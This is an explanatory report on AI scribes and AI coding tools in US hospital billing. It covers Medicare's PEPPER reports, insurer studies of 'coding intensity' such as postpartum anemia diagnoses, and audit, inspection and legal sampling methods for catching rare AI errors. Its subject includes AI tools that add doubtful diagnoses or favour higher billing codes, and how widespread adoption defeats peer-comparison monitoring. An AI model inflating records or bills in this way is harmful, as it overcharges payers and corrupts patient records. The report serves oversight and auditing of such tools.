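CMS paused PEPPER in 2023 to improve it. TMF Health Quality Institute's *Program to Evaluate Payment Patterns Electronic Report* announced a pause through the fall of 2024, but it lasted longer. CMS released a limited version in August 2025, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS relaunches PEPPER for short-term acute care hospitals* (2026). The full relaunch for short-term acute care hospitals came in December 2025, and other types of facility followed through September 2026, according to HCC Buddy's *PEPPER relaunch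 wraps in September* (2026). LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of care for older people, notes that CMS re-released the home health version with no changes.

Hospitals thus had no current PEPPER reports during much of the period in which AI scribes spread. The new reports partly fill the gap, since each covers the latest 12 quarters available. But as this window moves forward, the years before AI adoption are dropping out of the reports. The data in the hospital report scheduled for September 2026 end in March 2026 and go back no further than April 2023. PEPPER also covers only traditional Medicare.

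### What the counts reveal

Counts can reveal a change that reviewers would miss even if they read every chart correctly. Suppose a coding tool searches laboratory results for mildly abnormal values and proposes a diagnosis for each. A reviewer who reads 100 of these claims may find a laboratory value behind every diagnosis and pass them all. Only a count over time would show that the hospital now reports twice as many such diagnoses as it did two years ago.

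CMS says that PEPPER does not identify payment errors. In RACmonitor's *Understanding the PEPPER*, Ronald Hirsch, a physician who advises hospitals on billing, points out that a hospital with sicker patients should expect more stays with a CC or MCC. To check whether sicker patients explain a high rank, he suggests looking up the average risk score of each hospital's Medicare inpatients, which includes more diagnoses than the payment tier does. However, if software adds diagnoses to the claims, the risk score will rise too, and the hospital's high rank will seem justified.

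CMS also compares billers before it pays them. Since 2011, its Fraud Prevention System has screened traditional Medicare claims as they arrive, using fixed rules, comparisons with other billers and models built from past fraud cases. Some rules reject a claim automatically, but investigators follow up many alerts by looking at the provider. The comparisons work only while most other billers bill normally, whereas a fixed rule against an impossible claim works even if many hospitals submit one.

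### When the peers adopt the same tool

In a hypothetical coding target area, the 20th percentile is 12 percent and the 80th is 22 percent. Hospital A is a high outlier at 24 percent, while Hospital B, at 15 percent, has no flag. A new AI coding tool then raises the figure by six percentage points at every hospital that adopts it.

| | Before the tool | Every hospital adopts it | Nearly all adopt it, but the hospital in this row doesn't |
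|---|---|---|---|
| 20th to 80th percentile | 12 to 22 | 18 to 28 | 18 to 28 |
| Hospital A | 24, high outlier | 30, high outlier | 24, no flag |
| Hospital B | 15, no flag | 21, no flag | 15, low outlier |

If every hospital adopts the tool, six more stays in every 100 move into the higher tier and PEPPER flags the same hospitals as before. If nearly all adopt it, Hospital A loses its high flag and Hospital B becomes a low outlier, though neither has changed anything. Hospital B's managers may conclude that they are under-coding and buy the tool as well.

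PEPPER works better while adoption is rare. A hospital that goes from 18 to 24 percent while its peers' rates stay the same crosses the 22 percent limit and is flagged. As the tool spreads, the comparison becomes less sensitive, even though the total money at stake is growing.

The flags depend only on the comparison within each quarter, but PEPPER prints the percentile values for every quarter. Someone who compared the quarters would see the shift as a rise in the national 80th percentile from 22 to 28 percent. In Brundage Group's sample, that percentile stayed between 21.3 and 22.3 percent for nine quarters, so hospitals nationwide were probably not changing much in that target area.

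A hospital can also be compared with its own past. In the sample report, short surgical stays made up 15.0 percent of the total over the first five quarters and 27.7 percent over the last four. Nearly all of the increase came in a single quarter, when the share rose from 17.4 to 33.0 percent. Here the flag and the hospital's history agree. A hospital whose share rose from 8 to 16 percent would never have become a high outlier, and only its history would show that the share had doubled.

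The hospital's past has its own weaknesses as a baseline. The hospital may have opened a heart center or started to receive sicker patients from a nearby hospital that closed. Medicare may have changed the coding rules. And if the old records left out many real diagnoses, a return to the old rate would make the records less complete.

The better comparison uses both baselines, subtracting the change at hospitals that did not adopt a tool from the change over the same months at hospitals that did. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes one facility whose complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, while the rating at other facilities in the state rose 0.9 percent. This suggests an effect of about 6 percent, but one facility that an insurers' group chose as an illustration can't show that the effect is general.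 A proper study would have to include every adopter. Claims do not disclose AI use, so researchers have to identify adopters from another source, and as more hospitals adopt the tools, fewer remain for comparison.

### The insurers' estimates

The association represents the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, which pay these claims. In March 2026, its analytics partner, Blue Health Intelligence, published the most detailed study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). The study examined the insurers' commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 through March 2025. It included only DRGs with severity tiers and calculated the share of admissions in which a CC or MCC had raised the tier.

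At the 10 percent of hospitals with the fastest growth, this share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. At the other 90 percent, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. Some of the gap is built into the design, because researchers selected the first group for its fast growth. These hospitals also started below the others, so part of their increase could be catching up. But catching up alone does not explain why they ended more than four points above the rest.

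The researchers estimated the cost of the change by comparing actual spending in 2024–2025 with what the insurers would have spent if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. If an insurer pays $10,000 for a simple admission and $15,000 for a complex one, a rise in the complex share from 50 to 55 percent adds $25,000 to the cost of 100 admissions. The method counts all of that increase as the cost of "coding intensity", even if five more patients in 100 really were sicker.

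Blue Health Intelligence estimates that inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024 and that coding intensity caused about a fifth of the increase, or about 1.8 percent of inpatient spending per member. The association's estimates for all three years are $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

The link to AI is the weakest point. As Digital Health Insights notes, the study does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The researchers infer AI's role from the timing, adoption surveys, and press releases by vendors and hospitals. Coding intensity was rising long before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues themselves cite research that found increases from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019. A baseline fixed at the 2022–2023 level counts any continuation of that trend as part of the new problem.

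The study's best evidence concerns anemia after childbirth. A diagnosis of anemia from blood loss can raise the payment for a delivery, and a patient with severe anemia often needs a transfusion, which appears on the claim. At hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while the share with a transfusion rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9 to 8.2 percent of maternity admissions, and transfusions stayed at 1.1 percent.

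These figures fit both sides of the argument. The fast-growing hospitals began with half as many diagnoses as their peers, which suggests they were missing some. About half of their increase brought them level with the other hospitals, and the rest took them well past that level. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, because doctors usually treat mild anemia with iron. If a tool found many mild cases that doctors had left off the record, diagnoses would rise and transfusions would hardly change.

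One insurer went further and audited charts from maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 percent of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met clinical criteria for postpartum anemia. If that holds for all the system's cases, fewer than 4.7 percent of 2024 admissions had a valid diagnosis, so valid diagnoses can explain less than a quarter of the rise. This is strong evidence against that system, though the study does not give the number of charts or the criteria. The insurer also picked the system as one of the most extreme in the country, so it is not typical of hospitals, just as HHS-OIG's high-risk groups are not typical of a Medicare Advantage plan.

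The association published a second estimate, of $942 million in extra costs, in September 2026. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, describes this as the cost over about two years. According to *BCBSA* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, the association derived the figure from its members' claims for 2023 to 2025 and traced about 70 percent of it to secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after major bowel surgery, that moved claims into better-paid categories. The period overlaps with that of the March study, so the two inpatient estimates should not be added together.

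The association argues that a single laboratory value may be enough to produce some of these diagnoses, which makes them easy for software to find. Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, thinks technology-enabled upcoding is the more likely explanation when one of two similar hospitals with similar patients diverges from the other. But Luke Chalker, who leads the association's data science, told CNBC that multiple factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role". The $942 million is therefore an estimate of what more intensive coding cost these insurers, and AI's share of it is unknown. The release does not establish that any particular diagnosis was improper.

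### Office visits and doctors' revenue

Payment for an office visit depends on which of five levels of complexity it is assigned. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the health care data company Trilliant Health, looked at the two highest levels in six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of established patients' visits at these levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the system. For new patients, it rose by 12 to 20 points and reached 80 percent at one system.

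The study has no comparison group, and it starts too early to isolate the effect of ambient scribes, which hospitals adopted mostly in the last two years of the period. In 2021, new rules also let doctors choose the level by the difficulty of their decisions or by total time, with less weight on how thoroughly they had documented the history and examination. Trilliant had earlier found that the share of visits at level four across doctors' offices in general rose 6.5 points between 2018 and 2023, from 38.5 to 45.0 percent. The two measures differ slightly, but much of the increase at the six systems may have had nothing to do with scribes.

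Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among AI companies or among doctors in unrelated health systems. That reasoning doesn't rule out errors. If several health systems use a tool whose settings favor the higher of two plausible billing levels, their codes will rise together without anyone conspiring or noticing.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute reached a firmer conclusion from a workshop it held in January 2026: providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending. Its executive director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity. The providers' agreement is somewhat more credible because it goes against their interest. But the workshop kept speakers anonymous, and agreement among participants does not measure the size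 of the effect.

Peer-reviewed research with a comparison group is beginning to appear. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared physicians at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted a scribe with colleagues who did not. They measured visits, denied claims and relative value units, the points by which Medicare and other insurers weigh a doctor's services. The gain there was roughly $3,000 per physician per year, according to Advisory Board. Other estimates range widely:

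| Source of the figure | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Comparison of adopters and non-adopters in San Francisco | about $3,000 |
| Study of adopters, counting only the revenue from more visits | about $2,000 |
| One health system in PHTI's October 2026 report | about $12,000 |
| Case study of users of the scribe Suki | up to $12,000 |
| A scribe vendor's own claim | $13,000 |

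The second figure comes from Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, and the third from Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*. Axios reports the Suki result, and Wennberg and colleagues cite the vendor's claim. The two lowest figures come from studies that compared groups of clinicians. The highest comes from a vendor with a financial interest in the result, so anyone judging a scribe by its advertised revenue should expect less than the vendor claims.

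Revenue per clinician is also a poor measure of coding. A doctor who saves enough time to see 42 patients instead of 40 will bill 5 percent more with the same mix of codes. To study coding intensity, researchers have to divide relative value units by visits and check whether that average changed more among adopters than among their colleagues.

### Better records or inflated bills

Vendors reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation. HFMA (2026), the association of health care finance managers, quotes a provider expert who takes the same view of the March study. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the population is aging, chronic disease is more common, coding rules have changed, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient care. It also accuses insurers of using automated tools to cut payments without reading the records.

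PEPPER reports counts as well as percentages, and the counts can help distinguish a change in coding from a change in which patients are admitted. For example, if a hospital has 1,000 admissions, half of them complex, and 100 simple cases move to outpatient care, the complex share rises from 50 to 55.6 percent, but the number of complex admissions stays at 500. If a change in coding causes the same rise, total admissions stay at 1,000 and the number of complex ones rises to 556.

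Aging is a less convincing explanation for the fastest-growing hospitals, because it is slow and affects hospitals everywhere. The American Hospital Association also points to a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals' own codes determine that index, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients are no sicker.

To tell better records from inflated ones, researchers need evidence from a source other than the coding tool, such as the patient's hemoglobin level in the case of anemia. The following table shows a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 deliveries a year, of which 130 meet the clinical criteria for anemia. The share of admissions with an anemia diagnosis rises from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, as it did at the fast-growing hospitals in the March study.

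| Patients per 1,000 deliveries | Before the tool | After, if it finds missed cases | After, if it adds doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a diagnosis on the claim | 40 | 123 | 123 |
| With a diagnosis that meets the criteria | 36 | 115 | 40 |
| Meeting the criteria without a diagnosis | 94 | 15 | 90 |

Billing data supply only the first row, so they can't distinguish between the last two columns. An audit of claims with the diagnosis would supply the second row. The third row requires a sample of patients without the diagnosis, which payers have little reason to draw because those patients cost them nothing extra. The fairest design would sample both kinds of patient from before and after adoption, hide the dates from the reviewers, and have them apply one set of criteria to all the charts.

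Office visit codes are harder to check because no laboratory test measures how complex a doctor's decision was. Trilliant proposes comparing the code with the AI scribe's record of the visit, which is possible only if the scribe keeps the recording.

Knowing when each hospital switched on its AI tool would help settle AI's role in the rise. If coding jumps in March at one hospital and in October at another, and each hospital switched on its tool that same month, an aging population can't explain the jumps. The jumps would still not show whether the new codes are correct.

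A third possibility is that the added diagnoses are correct but hardly affect care, in which case an auditor could read every record without finding an error. Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the diagnoses are legitimate, while some raise the payment without influencing the patient's care. PHTI likewise expects more intensive coding to raise costs even if it is accurate. The higher tier's payment is based on the average cost of treating the patients whose complications human coders used to record. If software adds many milder cases, that average falls, and the insurer overpays until it changes its prices.

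Some insurers have started cutting payments without waiting for the evidence. In October 2025, Cigna began reducing many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code, according to Digital Health Insights. PHTI reports that insurers are also making across-the-board cuts. These lower payments to doctors who coded correctly as well as to those whose software inflated their codes, which gives careful doctors a reason to adopt software that documents more.

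## Sampling rules in financial audit, factory inspection and legal document review

Financial auditors, factory inspectors and lawyers had more items than they could check long before AI, and their sampling rules are designed for different questions from Medicare's. A Medicare contractor samples claims to work out how much money to reclaim. A financial auditor tests whether errors are rare enough to rely on a company's accounts, a factory inspector decides whether a production line can keep running with only light checks, and a lawyer estimates how many relevant documents the search software missed. A hospital with an AI scribe or an autonomous coding tool has reason to ask all of these questions.

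### Testing an error rate against a limit

Auditors rely partly on a company's own checks, which they call controls. Suppose a manager has to approve every payment above $5,000. The auditor draws a sample of these payments and checks each one for the approval. A payment without approval is a deviation. Auditors call this attribute sampling, because each item either has the required attribute or lacks it.

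The auditor first sets a tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which she would still rely on the control. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives example rates of 5 percent or less if the auditor depends heavily on the control and on this one sample, and 10 percent or more if other tests support her conclusion.

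An auditor who tests 59 items and finds no deviations can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the deviation rate is below 5 percent. A control that failed 5 percent of the time would produce 59 clean items in a row just under five times in 100. For a limit of 10 percent, 29 clean items are enough.

The PCAOB illustrates the rule with a sample of 60 items and a limit of 5 percent. An auditor who finds no deviations may accept the control, but one who finds two or more may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding the limit is too high. Two deviations in 60 is only 3.3 percent, but a control with a true rate of 5 percent would show two or fewer in about 42 of 100 such samples, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

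An auditor who expects an occasional deviation should plan a larger sample from the start, with 93 items to allow for one deviation or 124 to allow for two. If she starts with 59 and extends the sample to 93 only after finding a deviation, a control with a 5 percent deviation rate has two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises from about 5 to 7.5 percent.

A sample of 59 is far smaller than the 400 claims in the earlier example because the auditor only wants to know whether the error rate is above or below a limit. If an AI scribe got one note in 100 wrong, a sample of 59 notes would still contain no errors more than half the time.

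Financial auditors can also accept small samples because they have other evidence. In an appendix to AS 2315, the overall risk of missing a serious misstatement is the product of the risks that each check misses it. If the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5 percent, the company's controls would miss the misstatement half of the time, and the auditor's comparisons with other figures would miss it 30 percent of the time, then the sample may have a risk of missing it of 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or 33 percent.

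The multiplication is correct only if the checks fail independently. The comparisons add nothing if they miss exactly what the controls miss. The auditor can then allow the sample a risk of only 10 percent and needs about twice as many items. In a hospital, the clinician's review of an AI draft and the coder's reading of the signed note are hardly independent, because the coder sees only the note that the clinician approved.

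### What a clean sample leaves open

A deviation from a control isn't necessarily an error, since a payment without a required signature may still be correct. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on internal controls, auditors must test a control directly and can't infer that it works from finding no misstatements.

The main control on an AI scribe is the clinician's review of the draft. If 60 signed notes are all accurate, the scribe may have made no mistakes in them, so the hospital still doesn't know whether its clinicians would have caught one. To find out, an auditor could collect drafts that contained an error and check how often the error remained in the signed note.

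To find omissions, an auditor has to start from a source other than the record being checked. The PCAOB points out that auditors can't find unrecorded sales by sampling the recorded ones, but they can sample shipping documents and look for the sale that belongs to each. Likewise, an auditor who starts from the statements in a clinical note can find false statements but not missing ones. To find what is missing, she has to start from the recording of the visit and look for each important point in the note. If the tool keeps no recording, she has no comparable source to check the note against.

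### Sampling by the dollar

Attribute sampling gives a $50 payment the same weight as a $50,000 one. In monetary-unit sampling, every dollar is a sampling unit, so larger items are more likely to be selected. AS 2315 lists this method, which it calls "probability proportional to size", as an acceptable kind of random selection.

Suppose a hospital's claims for one month total $2 million and the auditor wants to select 100 dollars. Her software puts the claims in a row, picks a random dollar from the first $20,000, and takes every 20,000th dollar after it. She reviews in full every claim that contains a selected dollar. A $200 claim has a 1 in 100 chance of being reviewed, while a claim of $20,000 or more is always reviewed.

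If a $1,000 claim should have been $800, 20 percent of it is wrong. The auditor applies that percentage to the $20,000 interval and projects an overstatement of $4,000. If she finds no errors in the sample, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the claims are overstated by less than about $60,000, or 3 percent of the total.

The method is much weaker at finding amounts that are too low. A $200 claim that should have been $5,000 has only a 1 in 100 chance of review, and an unbilled service has no chance. The PCAOB notes that an amount can generally be overstated by no more than the recorded figure, while an understatement could be larger. The $60,000 limit therefore doesn't cover understatements.

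Dollar amounts are also a poor guide to clinical harm, since omitting a drug allergy may not change the payment. A hospital could instead select notes by a score for possible harm, but a dangerous note with a wrongly low score would be as hard to find as the underbilled claim.

### Why auditors may test a program only once

Auditors need samples of 59 or more because people are inconsistent. A clerk who rejects an invalid claim on Monday may accept one on Friday. But a billing program that rejects a claim because the discharge date is earlier than the admission date should reject every such claim, so an auditor who has seen it reject one learns very little from another 58 tests.

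Auditing standards allow for this difference. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 330* is the Australian version of ISA 330, the international standard on how auditors respond to risk. Its rule for automated controls is based on the "inherent consistency of IT processing". Auditors can expect an automated control to keep working the same way unless someone changes the program or the permanent data it uses, so they may not need to test it more extensively. Auditors often call this approach a "test of one", though neither the Australian standard nor the PCAOB's sets the number at one.

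In the United States, AS 2201 lets auditors carry a control's test result forward from year to year, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the control to set a baseline and may skip that test the next year if she verifies that the control has not changed. The company also needs effective controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, which she must keep testing. Most of her work therefore shifts from checking the program's output to checking the records of who changed what.

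The PCAOB also describes how an unchanged program can go wrong. A program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates, and someone may alter the table. A control designed for positive amounts stops working when negative amounts appear in the file. Auditors therefore have to set a new baseline from time to time, sooner if an error would have serious consequences. Benchmarking works best for stable programs, especially purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers modify the code.

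### Where the rule fails for language models

AI scribes and many coding tools run on language models, which are computer programs too, but one careful test at installation doesn't justify relying on them until the next update. A single test is enough only if the auditor knows which inputs the program treats alike. The rule about discharge dates has one condition, so a single claim tests it. A language model has no such list of conditions for an auditor to read. A scribe that correctly records "I've never had a stroke" may still fail on "Stroke? No, that was my mother." Many tools also choose their words partly at random, so even a tool that passes a test may later produce a different note from the same recording.

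A language model also differs from a staff of clerks in that it can repeat the same flaw for everyone who uses it. If 200 clinicians wrote their own notes instead of sharing an AI scribe, they would make mostly different mistakes. Suppose a scribe writes "milligrams" whenever someone mentions a dose in micrograms, a thousandfold error, and such doses come up in 0.5 percent of visits. A random sample of 59 notes will miss the flaw about 74 percent of the time, and the auditor will then correctly conclude that fewer than 5 percent of the notes are wrong.

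The hospital then introduces the scribe in its thyroid clinic, where 60 percent of visits involve a dose in micrograms. The scribe gets 60 percent of the notes there wrong, even though nobody has changed the program. The same thing happened to the PCAOB's control when negative amounts appeared, but an engineer could have found that limitation in advance by reading the code.

Changes to the program are also harder to control. A scribe's output depends on its model, prompts, templates and settings, and perhaps on what it retrieves from the patient's history. A customer who can't modify purchased accounting software can be fairly sure that it stays the same, but an AI vendor can replace the model at any time. A baseline is therefore useful only if the hospital knows which release produced each note.

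Vendors may not supply this information readily. The *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, reports that vendors of audit tools typically limit what they disclose, to protect their intellectual property. Audit firms therefore struggle to establish whether the tools they buy work as intended. The IAASB understands that small firms have the most difficulty. Small medical practices that buy scribes probably have even less leverage.

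The PCAOB observes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. This part of the old reasoning still holds for language models, and the difference is especially large because one failure that the hospital can reproduce proves that a flaw exists. The hospital can also keep each known failure as a test case and rerun them all on every new release, which protects against the return of old faults but not against new ones.

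IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards on August 5. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which asks Australian auditors for their views, reports that the draft of ISA 330 contains guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. Comments to the IAASB are due by December 15, 2026, and the new standards would take effect about 18 months or more after approval.

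The same draft would make the consistency of controls matter more. Auditors now have to test transactions or balances directly in every material part of the accounts, however low the risk. The AUASB reports that the IAASB wants to drop this requirement and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone in narrow circumstances, which exclude significant risks. An auditor who relied on those tests alone would have no direct tests of transactions to reveal the errors if an AI control became less reliable after she tested it.

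### Factory inspection: checking more when quality falls

Financial auditors mostly examine a period that is over or nearly over. A factory inspector has to catch bad items before they leave the building, while the line keeps producing more. Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for this in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943):

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
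2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
3. If one of these is defective, go back to inspecting every item.

The inspectors replace each defective item they find with a good one. If every item has the same probability p of being defective, the average share of items they inspect is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

where (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance that i items in a row are good. With i = 500 and f = 2 percent, the plan gives these results:

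| Defective before inspection | Items inspected | Defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.40% |
| 1% | 76% | 0.24% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 0.004% |

When 0.1 percent of items are bad, inspectors typically check about 650 items before they see 500 good ones in a row. They then sample from about 50,000 items before they find another defect. When 1 percent are bad, they check about 15,100 items to get 500 good ones in a row, then sample from only about 5,000 before they find another defect. The inspectors' workload adjusts to product quality without anyone having to estimate the defect rate first.

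The last column never rises above about 0.43 percent, whatever the original defect rate. At high rates, the inspectors check nearly everything and remove nearly all the defects. There are few defects at low rates, but almost all of them get through. When one item in 1,000 is bad, the plan removes only about 3 percent of the bad items.

These figures assume that the inspectors recognize every defect. They also assume that defects occur independently and at a constant rate, so that 500 good items in a row are evidence about the items that follow. In 1953, Gerald Lieberman worked out the worst case without a constant rate, in which the line makes only good items during full inspection and only bad ones once sampling begins. The inspectors check 500 good items and switch to sampling, and on average 49 bad items pass before they catch one. This means 49 of every 550 items leave the factory defective,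 or 8.9 percent, which is about 20 times the limit of 0.43 percent.

A faulty AI release can arrive just after a long run of good notes, which does not happen on an ordinary production line. If the release spoils half of all notes, reviewers who sample 2 percent will find a spoiled one after 100 notes on average, and the plan works well. If it spoils one in 1,000, they will find the first after 50,000 notes on average. The hospital would also have to hold back notes during full inspection, as a factory holds back its goods, and this is difficult when another doctor needs the note that afternoon.

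### Legal document review: sampling what the software discarded

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have millions of files to search. Lawyers label some examples, software ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance, and the lawyers read only those near the top. They then need to know how many of the unread documents are relevant.

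*The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (2013) defines elusion as the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In an elusion test, legal reviewers draw a random sample of the discarded documents and read it.

Suppose the software discards 900,000 of a million documents, and the lawyers find 60,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it kept. They sample 1,500 of the discarded documents and find six relevant ones. The elusion rate is therefore 0.4 percent, or about 3,600 missed documents, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found, is about 94 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 1,300 to 7,800 missed documents, or recall of 88 to 98 percent. Even if the sample had contained no relevant documents, the lawyers could only have concluded that the software missed fewer than about 1,800.

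A search can miss most of the relevant documents and still have a low elusion rate. If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents in the pile they read, the same 0.4 percent would mean that the software had missed 3,600 of the 5,600 relevant documents, and recall would be 36 percent. Anyone who reports an elusion rate should report recall too.

Lawyers who know that a document was discarded may be inclined to call it irrelevant. In 2018, Grossman, the court's special master in an antitrust case over chicken prices, set out a validation procedure that avoids this. An expert on the case reads a mixture of 500 documents that human reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded, without knowing which is which. Under the order, recall of about 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review, depending also on what kind of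 documents the search missed. A lawsuit can tolerate losing a quarter of the relevant emails, especially if many repeat what others contain, but a hospital could hardly accept a filter that missed a quarter of the dangerous errors.

The test suits autonomous coding tools that send doubtful records to human coders and process the rest themselves. Suppose a tool flags 10,000 of 100,000 records, and the coders find 1,500 errors among them, a rate of 15 percent. An auditor then samples 1,500 of the 90,000 unflagged records and finds 30 errors, a rate of 2 percent. This implies about 1,800 errors in records that no one would otherwise have read. The flags therefore caught only about 45 percent of all errors, even though the error rate was much higher in the flagged records.

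Lawyers run the test on a fixed set of documents, and if the client hands over another 200,000 afterwards, they have to sample those too. A coding tool leaves more records unflagged every day, so the hospital has to keep sampling for as long as it uses the tool.

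## The mathematics of rare errors

A sample of a few hundred records works well when one record in ten or one in fifty is wrong. The worst errors in AI-written notes, such as a missing drug allergy, are probably much rarer. Suppose a health system's AI scribe drafts five million notes a year and one in 10,000 contains a serious error. That makes 500 notes with serious errors, and an auditor who reads a few hundred notes will very probably see none of them.

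### The chance of finding one

If a share p of the notes is bad, a note picked at random is good with probability 1 − p. A sample of n notes is entirely good only if this happens n times in a row, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad note is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an error in one note out of 10,000, the formula gives:

| Notes reviewed | Chance of at least one bad note |
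|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

To find the sample size that gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad note, the auditor solves 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05 and gets 29,956. At five minutes per note, 30,000 reviews take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. The reviewers would find only about three of the 500 bad notes, so they would learn that the problem exists but correct almost none of it.

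If one note in 10,000 contains a particular error, a hospital that reviews 100 notes a month would take more than eight years, on average, to find the first one. It would have an 89 percent chance of finding none in a year. If a new release made the error ten times as common, the hospital would still have about a 30 percent chance of finding none in the year's 1,200 reviews.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes how such a run of zeros nearly misled researchers. They made a tool fail at random, at set rates, to see how an AI model would react, and they expected the reaction to collapse when failures became very rare. At the three lowest rates, there were too few trials for the tool to fail in any of the 90 test cells. On a graph, these cells would have looked exactly like the predicted collapse.

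A vendor's tests can miss an error in the same way. If the vendor checks 10,000 notes before release, it has a 37 percent chance of finding none with this error, and the health system would still get 500 such notes a year. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect failures that developers never observed to become prominent once very many people use a model. They estimate the probability of rare outputs by steering the model toward them, because ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

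### What a clean sample rules out

If the auditor reads 100 notes and finds no serious error, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives zero plus or minus zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, warns that the common approximate methods do not work when researchers observe no adverse events. *SignalCount* (2026), on estimating how many documents in a collection match a description, also rejects a zero-to-zero interval because the sample can't support that much certainty.

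The auditor can instead ask how high the error rate could be before a clean sample became a surprise. If she counts anything with less than a 5 percent chance as a surprise, the upper limit U is the rate at which

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05

and therefore U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small U the logarithm of 1 − U is about −U. The upper limit is therefore close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. They apply it to samples of more than 30 patients.

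For 100 clean notes, the limit is about 3 percent, so the year's five million notes could include up to 148,000 bad ones. To bring the limit below one in 1,000, the auditor needs 2,995 clean notes. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure for false alarms by software that detects AI-written text. To bring the limit below one in 10,000, she needs 29,956 clean notes, the same number as before, because she has solved the same equation for a different unknown.

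A clean sample doesn't mean that future notes will be free of errors. The limit holds only if the auditor sets the sample size in advance and applies the result to the release she sampled.

A good tool can fail such a test. If its true error rate is one in 20,000, which is half the limit of one in 10,000, it has a 22 percent chance of producing 30,000 notes without an error. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent. An auditor who wants to allow for one error has to plan for about 47,000 reviews from the start, because the upper limit on the error rate after one error in n notes is about 4.7/n.

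The rule of three also covers only an error the auditor named beforehand. Real samples usually contain some errors, and the auditor may want to put a limit on every kind that did not appear. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple limit for this case. With M possible kinds of error and 95 percent confidence, it is

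ln(M / 0.05) / n

For 20 kinds of error this is about 6/n, so the auditor needs twice as many reviews as for one kind. Colombi and colleagues prove that if nobody can list the possible kinds in advance, the auditor cannot fix a useful limit of this sort before sampling. The limit has to depend on which errors the sample contains and how often each one occurs.

### Lower limits and upper limits

Medicare's contractors normally demand repayment of the lower confidence limit of the estimated overpayment, which CMS (2019) calls "conservative" because it favors the provider. For patients, the upper limit is the conservative figure, because they are harmed when the error rate is underestimated. The table gives both limits for the year's five million notes, each with 95 percent confidence.

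| Sample | Lower limit | Point estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 notes, none bad | 0 | 0 | 148,000 |
| 100 notes, 1 bad | 2,600 | 50,000 | 233,000 |
| 30,000 notes, none bad | 0 | 0 | 500 |
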